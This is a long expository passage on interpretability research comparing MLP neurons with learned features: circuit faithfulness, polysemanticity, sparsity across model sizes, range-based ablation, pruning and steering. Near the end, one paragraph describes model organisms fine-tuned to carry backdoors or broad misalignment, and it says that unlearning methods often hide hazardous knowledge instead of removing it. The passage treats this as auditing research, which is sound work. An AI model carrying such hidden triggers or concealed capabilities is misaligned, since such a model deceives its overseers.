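Another way to compare neurons with learned features is to count how many of each it takes to reproduce a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. They used four sentence templates, including "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to prefer "does" to "do" as the next word. For each template, they scored the neurons on 300 minimal pairs and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others.

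They kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. They then measured *faithfulness*:

F = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct verb, as a difference between logits. M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else set to its average, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. If these give preferences of 5, 4.5 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. *Completeness* uses the same formula but sets the circuit to its average and leaves everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model, and the rest of the model can't produce it without the circuit.

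Neurons looked much better than in earlier comparisons partly because Arora and colleagues used the activations of the hidden neurons in each MLP layer. Earlier researchers had often compared SAE features with the coordinates of the layer's output, which are coordinates of the residual stream and have no special meaning. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

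They also changed how they scored the neurons. The usual method, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient at several points (ten in their tests) between a neuron's activations on the two inputs. Their method, *RelP*, takes the gradient once, but from a simplified copy of the model:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m_copy/∂v

where v and v′ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs. For each input, the copy replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result. For example, many current models use the function x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1. The copy holds σ(x) at its current value, so the function becomes multiplication by a constant.

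Gating needs a further correction because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each number by its gradient gives a score of 2 × 3 = 6 for the first and 3 × 2 = 6 for the second, which add up to 12, twice the product. RelP therefore halves both scores. Arora and colleagues used the simplified copy only to compute the scores, and tested every circuit in the original model.

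With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, though the paper's abstract gives the circuit size as roughly 100. Circuits made of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features. The neuron circuits were still small when the researchers scored the neurons without the alternative sentences.

The circuit consists of the neurons that determine whether the verb is singular or plural. Replacing the other neurons' activations with their averages preserves much of what the test sentences have in common, including the information that a verb comes next, so the result doesn't show that the model needs only 200 neurons to write a sentence.

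In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied using learned features in a different model. RelP identified 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They sorted these into six groups matching the earlier study's categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the two "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of another state. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

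Choosing 23 of 257 neurons leaves most of the circuit unexplained. Some of the chosen neurons also fit their group only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". That neuron can help the model say "Austin" but doesn't represent only Austin. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to cluster them. Researchers who start from neurons therefore still need groups, but they can form them after finding which neurons matter, without first training a dictionary.

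*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that perform addition. The model uses them for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups according to the period of a repeating numerical pattern. For instance, a pattern that repeats every ten numbers can track the last digit. Here too, researchers can list the shared neurons individually, but they need the groups to explain how the neurons add.

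The two approaches sometimes find the same unit. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identifies transcoder features that match a single neuron in what activates them, how active they are on each input, and what they add to the residual stream. Training a transcoder to find these features gains little over studying the neurons directly. Only features with no matching neuron could justify the extra training.

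### What counts as one job

Even the neurons in a small circuit could each have several meanings, so Cammarata estimates how many jobs each neuron has. In a gated layer, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata calls each sign a *pole* and counts the two separately. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood.

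Neurons look more specialized if we count the positive and negative sides of their activation, called poles, separately. Suppose a neuron promotes the names of rivers when its activation is positive and legal terms when it is negative. Counting poles gives two units with one function each, instead of one neuron with two unrelated functions. This makes sense because the neuron can't perform both functions on the same token. But two tasks could both depend on this neuron through different poles.

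A *job* is also broader than a topic. One neuron responded to the *Titanic* and seemed to have other, unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The automated tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata reports that jobs that seem unrelated almost always turn out to be related on closer study.

Weak activations make the count less certain. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people associated with him. Whether these count as one subject or several depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on how closely related subjects must be to count as one. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and warns against reading too much into the 90% figure. Among strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. The 1.7% figure from 2023 and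 the 90% figure from 2026 are not directly comparable, because the model, the tools and the definition all changed.

### Sparsity, modes and simulation

Tigges and colleagues tried to make the case for neurons with experiments that depend less on human judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. At each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts the model had chosen and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

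Weak activations therefore contribute little to the model's ordinary predictions, even when added together. They also tend to be the hardest to interpret. A description can account for most of a neuron's effect on the model by covering only its strongest activations, roughly the top 3% and the bottom 3% of its range.

But sparsity doesn't show that these strong activations have one meaning. In the toy models of superposition, neurons were most likely to represent several features when the features were rare. A neuron shared by two rare features would be inactive on most inputs but still polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues therefore needed separate evidence about what the strong activations do.

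They looked for it by tracing a neuron's connections on many pieces of text and grouping similar patterns of connections into modes. Suppose a neuron responds to "Denver" and "Aspen". If similar earlier neurons activate it in both cases, and it affects similar later neurons, the two responses belong to one mode, perhaps for Colorado. If the neuron also responds to tornadoes through different connections, it has a second mode. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare tornado mode.

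Their finding that most neurons have only one important mode takes the size of each effect into account, so a neuron can have a second, unrelated meaning and still count as having one dominant mode. This approach is reasonable for explaining the model's usual behaviour, but it could hide a mode that matters a lot for an unusual task.

Their last experiments tested whether short descriptions of neurons were accurate. AI agents studied each neuron and wrote a description. A judge model then used the description, without seeing the neuron, to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because anyone who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out most random passages, but passages about Utah would be harder to rule out.

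Simulation is more demanding because the judge has to estimate the neuron's activation at every token. On text that strongly activated the neuron, these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard without knowing something about what activates a neuron. Still, a description can identify the strongest trigger and miss a weaker, unrelated one. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

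### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output in each case, instead of grouping the texts that activate it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

The result measures how often a neuron contributes two concepts at once, so it is compatible with one neuron serving different concepts at different times. Suppose the neuron for rivers and legal terms appears in 100 sampled cases, with a positive activation in half and a negative one in the other half. It contributes one concept in every case, so the count of mixed cases is zero, yet someone reading all 100 texts would find two unrelated subjects. The 1% is also a share of cases, not of neurons, so we can't infer from it how many neurons ever serve two concepts.

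Even with the same sign, one neuron can help with unrelated subjects, as the "John" neuron does, while its output keeps one meaning.

The 1% figure seems hard to reconcile with Avrahamy and colleagues' finding that researchers can split a neuron's output vector into several vocabulary channels. The channels may often be related in meaning, or the weaker ones may usually have too little effect to count. Both groups studied versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers could test these explanations by applying both methods to the same neurons.

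Shone and Dunlap tested two other common objections to neurons. One is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A neuron group can therefore include neurons from several layers that push the model towards the same word.

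Facts depend on many neurons, and the other objection is that this makes them too spread out to trace. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still follow how the model recalls it. Similarly, in the Dallas example, the individual neurons are readable even though the answer depends on a group.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. So even if neurons are interpretable, learning a combination of activations can still be worth the effort for detection.

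Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers without spare capacity probably use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. The residual stream has a greater need for compression, and superposition everywhere would cause so much interference that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's parameters into components and found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

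That last point is suggestive, but the number of components may depend on the method, as the number of SNMF features does. The distinction between the two locations is still useful, because SAEs could be necessary for the residual stream even if they aren't needed for MLP neurons.

### Larger models use more neurons

The most detailed reply to the sparsity result is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reversed Tigges and colleagues' experiment. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than the number of neurons to keep, and measured how many neurons a model needed to stay within that limit. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were *dense*, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons in each layer, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

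In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed at each token still rose.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
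| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers weaken the hope that sparsity alone will make large models easy to understand, because nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for each token. The numbers are still consistent with the claim that each neuron has a clear role, since a larger model may use more neurons with narrower roles, as Cammarata describes in image models. The larger models also start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise allows them a smaller absolute increase.

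The contrast with Arora and colleagues' circuit of about 200 neurons is less surprising because the two tests differed. Their circuit only had to preserve the choice between a singular and a plural verb, with the other neurons held at their averages. In the 23-model test, the neurons that were kept had to preserve the model's prediction of the next word, whatever it was, while the others were set to zero.

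inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested. Their experiment had left alone a *shared expert*, a part of each layer that processes every token. Including its neurons raised the share they had kept from about 8% to about 18% of the active neurons. When the recount ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within a 2.9% rise. The result survives in a weaker form, since the model can still do without most of its active neurons at any one token.

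Another objection is that neurons in a mixture-of-experts layer may look selective because of the *router*, which assigns each token to particular experts. If the router sends an expert only tokens from computer code, that expert's neurons will seem to respond selectively to code, whatever they would do on other text. The study tested this in two models by grouping the same tokens with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of by the router's assignments. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens.

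It isn't clear that the same is true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because the study didn't run this check on that model, and its choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata also reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, which would be surprising if the router explained most of the results. A direct test would compare how well descriptions predict neurons in a dense model and in a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data.

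### Whether ordinary text is enough

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another critic, testingthewaters (2026), praised the Goodfire work but asked which texts its conclusions came from. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate a model's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a description that works on familiar text may fail. The post presents no new data but suggests several kinds of text to try, including patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, random words, jailbreaks, system prompts, and odd tokens known to make models misbehave.

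This worry has some precedent. Shone and Dunlap note earlier findings that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. A neuron that seems to respond only to city names in a dataset of travel articles might also respond to chemical formulae, but nobody would know unless the dataset included chemistry. Tigges and colleagues' collection of 10 billion tokens makes such gaps less likely for common subjects, but perhaps not for rare ones.

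The critic proposes that an explanation should let us predict more about what the model will do than we could from the prompt alone. Predicting that a Colorado neuron will be active on a passage about Denver doesn't meet this standard, but predicting which wrong city the model will name after a change to that neuron might.

### Neurons with several descriptions

Other researchers tried to describe all of a neuron's meanings rather than only its main one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a unit several descriptions and measures how similar they are. PRISM found that one unit in the last layer of GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI's project had labelled as having one meaning, responded to quantities and time periods, to personal experiences or opinions, and to indefinite articles before certain nouns. The study found highly diverse sets of concepts across the language-model features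 it analysed.

*NeuronScope* (2026) takes a similar approach using several AI agents. It starts with the texts that strongly activate a neuron and treats them as a mixture of K groups, where K is 1 for a neuron with a single meaning. One agent proposes broad explanations, and others break these into simpler ones and cluster them. Another agent then checks each description against the neuron's activations and revises it.

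These methods can catch a second meaning that a single description would leave out, but they can also split one role into several. For the "John" neuron, passages about hacking tools and passages about the Bible would naturally get different descriptions, and PRISM would count the difference as a sign of polysemanticity. But an analysis of the neuron's output would show that it promotes the same name in both.

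PRISM's GPT-2 XL example does not refute Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B either. GPT-2 XL is an older model without gating, which Arora and colleagues suggest may let a model represent more features while keeping its neurons sparse. Applying PRISM or *NeuronScope* to the neurons studied by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues would be much more informative. If many of those neurons had several strong and unrelated effects on the output, that would be strong evidence against the claim that neurons are clean.

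### Which disagreements are about facts

The methods can give different descriptions of the same neuron even when their findings about everything it does are the same. The table shows the description each would probably give of the "John" neuron and the invented neuron for rivers and legal terms.

| Way of counting | The "John" neuron | The rivers and law neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the activating texts (PRISM, *NeuronScope*) | Several | Two |
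| Concepts contributed at once (Shone and Dunlap) | One | One |
| Jobs for each pole (Cammarata) | One for the negative pole | One for each pole |
| Modes of connection (Tigges and colleagues) | One or more, depending on its connections | Probably two |

No experiment can show which row gives the true number of concepts, because the rows count different things. Hacking tools and the Gospels can count as two concepts or as two occasions for saying "John", depending on what one wants to explain. One needs both subjects to predict when the neuron will be active, but the name alone may be enough to explain how the neuron affects the answer.

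Other disagreements are about facts. Researchers can test whether the router explains the selectivity of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and whether descriptions still work on jailbreaks or random words. They can also measure how often a neuron's strong activations have unrelated effects, if they define "strong" and "unrelated" in advance. The 90% estimate lacks such definitions, so it is hard to confirm or refute. inneratom-ai plans to test the estimate with a labelling study.

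Researchers could avoid much of the argument about definitions by comparing predictions. They could give one judge a description of a neuron's main function and another a description of the same length that covers several meanings. Both judges would predict the neuron's activations on new text and how ablating it would change the model's answer. If the second judge did no better, the extra meanings would matter little in practice. The same test could compare neurons with SAE features, using equal numbers of each.

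The evidence favours starting with MLP neurons when comparing tasks. A neuron is the same unit in every task, whereas a learned feature may disappear when the SAE is retrained. If a neuron's sign, its effect on the output and the components that use its output are the same in two tasks, there is little reason to train an SAE just to explain the overlap. Researchers still need groups of neurons when these differ, or when the answer depends on many neurons that each match it only loosely, as with "say Austin".

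## Changing one skill when its neurons are shared

Shared neurons are a problem for anyone who wants to change what a model can do by editing it, steering its output or *pruning* it (permanently deleting parts of the network). Switching off a neuron removes its contribution to every feature and task that uses it.

In the earlier six-neuron example, task A used features f₁ and f₂, and task B used f₂ and f₃. Ablating neurons 1, 2 and 3 would remove f₁, but it would also make task B worse, because f₂ depends on neuron 3 too. Ablating only neurons 1 and 2 would spare task B but leave part of f₁ in neuron 3. Onami and colleagues' results suggest that this compromise can work. When they left the common units alone, zeroing the units for one task harmed mainly that task.

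A compromise is harder to find when two skills need the same neurons to activate differently. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons most important for a language model's safety overlap substantially with those most important for its helpfulness, but not with those for reasoning. Activating the shared neurons as they would be for helpfulness made the models less safe, and the reverse change made them less helpful. If the two skills do need different activations, no fixed setting of these neurons suits both, and an edit would have to depend on the input.

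### Changing a neuron only within a range

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, introduced a method of this kind, called NeuronLens. It changes a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of one concept, such as news about sport. To find the range, they record the neuron's activation on labelled examples of the concept and calculate the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ. The range is

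[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

which contains about 99% of the values if they follow a bell curve. NeuronLens sets the activation to zero if it falls inside the range and otherwise leaves it alone.

This would work well for the invented neuron that promotes the names of rivers when its activation is positive and legal terms when it is negative. If its activation on text about rivers had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the range would run from 1 to 5, and the neuron could still promote legal terms. But a range can't separate two uses of a neuron with similar activations.

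The method's "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model, not MLP neurons. Haider and colleagues tested it on five sets of labelled text. On two sets of film reviews, labelled positive or negative, it gave much the same results as zeroing whole neurons. The other three sets covered four news topics, six emotions and 14 types of encyclopedia article. For each concept, they selected the 50% of coordinates with the highest average activity in GPT-2, and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They zeroed these coordinates either completely or only within the concept's range. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost.

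| Model and labels | Target concept, whole neurons | Target concept, ranges | Other concepts, whole neurons | Other concepts, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, article types | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
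| Llama, article types | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges erased the target concept about as well as zeroing whole neurons, and it damaged the other concepts less in every row of the table. The damage in Llama was still severe. Accuracy on the other article types fell from 100% to about 34% with ranges, and to 9%, which is close to guessing, with whole neurons. General language ability declined less. Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 with whole neurons.

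The remaining damage is unsurprising because the ranges are wide. Suppose a neuron's activations for two concepts have the same standard deviation and means that are three standard deviations apart. The first concept's range would include 31% of the second concept's activations, even though the two sets would look well separated on a graph. The means would have to be about 4.8 standard deviations apart to reduce that share to 1%.

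Haider and colleagues also measured the overlap directly by comparing activations for every pair of concepts. The overlap was below 25% in about two-thirds of comparisons for GPT-2 on article types, but in only 4% for Llama on emotions. In the table, using ranges prevented the largest share of the collateral damage in the first case (about 90%) and the smallest in the second (about 15%).

A gentler version reduces activations instead of always setting them to zero. It multiplies each activation x in the range by

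0.5 × |x − μ| / 2.5σ

so an activation at the mean becomes zero and one at the edge of the range is halved. For Llama on article types, this reduced the average loss on other concepts from about 66 points to 19. But the average loss on the target also fell, from 99 points to 69, and for one type it was only 24. Some of the improvement therefore came from erasing less of the target.

The results were better for narrower concepts. In one test, Llama had to predict which pronoun came next. Zeroing whole neurons for "they" lowered accuracy on "they" by 50 points and on other pronouns by 40. Using ranges instead lowered accuracy on "they" by 61 points and on the others by only 9. It is unclear how well this would carry over to MLP neurons. They are often nearly inactive and occasionally very active, so a bell curve may describe their activations poorly.

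### Pruning a network to one skill

A developer might want to keep one skill and remove the rest, for example to make a coding assistant that is small and knows nothing about biological weapons. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether pruning can do this, starting with small networks trained on an artificial task.

Each input had 18 data bits and six control bits, and each control bit had its own three data bits. When one control bit was on, the network had to output whether the number of 1s among its data bits was odd or even. When several were on, the network had to do the same for all of their data bits combined. One compound skill used the first three control bits and another used the last three, so each depended on nine data bits, with none in common.

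Michaud and colleagues tried to keep the first skill and remove the second. They scored each neuron by how much the loss on the first skill changed without it:

s = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

They then deleted neurons in order, starting with the lowest scores. Accuracy on the first skill soon fell, although 1,000 steps of further training on that skill could restore it in the pruned network. But the second skill could often be partly restored too, even after they had deleted as many neurons as the first skill could tolerate. A thousand steps is too few to learn such a skill from scratch, so some of the second skill's mechanism must have survived.

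The skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for the first skill removed the second completely. One would expect this if some of the sharing was accidental, since the two skills used different data.

Training the network differently before pruning gave much better results. Michaud and colleagues trained it for another 10,000 steps on the first skill alone, with a penalty called *group lasso*:

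R = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²)

Here each group g contains all the weights into and out of one neuron, along with its bias, and θᵢ is one of these numbers. Because of the square root, the penalty for a given total of squared weights is lower when the weights are concentrated in a few neurons. Two neurons whose groups each have a length of 1 give a penalty of 2. One neuron with the same total of squared weights has a length of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.4.

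After this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning. The penalty had pushed the first skill onto fewer neurons and shrunk weights that only the second skill needed, because nothing in the training favored keeping them. Since the method itself separates the skills, its success doesn't show that they were separate beforehand.

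The researchers also tried to specialize Llama-3.2-1B in predicting Python code. Deleting the MLP neurons with the lowest estimated importance for Python quickly made its predictions worse, but further training on Python repaired much of the damage. After a moderate amount of this training, deleting random neurons instead worked equally well. They concluded that the model had no clear division between "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that they could find with their importance scores.

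This does not necessarily conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that ablating the top neurons for one kind of task mostly spares the others. They ablated 0.1% of the neurons, whereas Michaud and colleagues deleted as many as 80% in some runs. Damaging a skill by removing a few important neurons is much easier than isolating it by removing everything else. The retraining may also have hidden real differences between the deleted neurons, since the model could learn to work around either kind of loss.

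The Python experiment didn't test whether the model had lost its other skills, and the researchers acknowledge that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. Imprecise pruning can still be useful for making a small model. Pruning and retraining Llama-3.2-1B took much less data than training a model of the same size from scratch to predict Python equally well.

### Detecting and steering with neurons

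Researchers can also use a neuron without switching it off, either by reading its activation to detect a kind of text or by adding its output vector to the residual stream to steer the model. Shone and Dunlap tested both uses in open models. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose the neurons, using automated descriptions, the passages that most activated each neuron, and what it contributed to the output.

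These are the neurons that matched trained methods at steering but were usually worse detectors than trained classifiers. One likely reason is that a neuron chosen for its response to harmful text may also respond to harmless text. A trained classifier can use other activations to correct for this. Steering avoids the problem because the researcher decides when to add the vector, but the model still receives everything the vector promotes.

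Another option is to adjust important neurons by different amounts. Wang and colleagues left the weights of their two vision-language models unchanged and learned a multiplier for each important neuron, with a penalty for moving the model's predictions far from the original ones. This improved performance on all four tasks in both models. Each task had its own multipliers, which makes sense for neurons that several tasks share, since the best multiplier for one task may be wrong for another. However, a user would need to know which task the model was doing before applying them.

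Sharing also affects skills that a model learns later. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. The fine-tuned models were *model organisms*, which researchers train to have a problem they want to study. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output.

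Researchers found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. Auditors can therefore use what they know about the original neurons to look for hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned model. But switching off the neurons behind a new behaviour could also damage their original functions. In a separate test of methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge, most methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

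### Neurons, ranges or directions

The alternative to changing neurons or ranges of their activations is to change a direction or subspace that combines many neurons. Saha and colleagues showed in small networks that this can separate tasks that cannot be separated by any division of the neurons. Haider and colleagues compared ranges with directions in Llama on the four news topics. They calculated each topic's direction as the difference between the average activations on that topic and on the others, then steered the model away from it.

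For two topics, steering erased the target almost completely while the other topics dropped by only 1 and 3 points, compared with 34 and 39 for ranges. For a third, both methods substantially damaged the other topics. For the fourth, steering barely affected the target. Calculating the direction from the last token instead of an average over tokens made steering work on this topic, but the model's perplexity then rose by 3.8. So a direction can be far more precise than a range, but the results depend heavily on how the direction is found.

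The size of the change also matters. In the same model, removing everything along the direction, instead of subtracting a fixed amount, ruined performance on every topic. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steered well towards their own task but, when added together, could steer towards an unrelated one. Testing a direction at one strength, or by itself, therefore isn't enough. Because the vectors were trained to behave this way, the results don't show how often it happens by accident.

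Learned features don't avoid these problems. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Haider and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features still mixed concepts in Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing whole features raised perplexity by 6 to 10, whereas zeroing them only within a concept's range raised it by less than 1. Ranges and features can therefore be used together.

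| What to change | What it requires | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole neurons | A score for how much each neuron matters to the skill | Harming other tasks that use the neurons, or leaving part of the skill in other neurons |
| Activation ranges | Labelled examples of the concept, to estimate each range | Harming concepts with overlapping ranges, or missing activations outside the range on unfamiliar text |
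| Directions or subspaces | Labelled or paired examples, or a trained dictionary | Choosing a direction the model doesn't use, or causing different effects at different strengths |

Neuron overlap also helps developers decide where to look for side effects. If they remove a skill and then test the model on a broad mix of tasks, a good average score could hide serious damage to the few tasks that share the most neurons with that skill. Testing the model on those tasks first would be a better check. Briefly retraining the model on the removed skill would also help show whether the skill was gone or only hidden.
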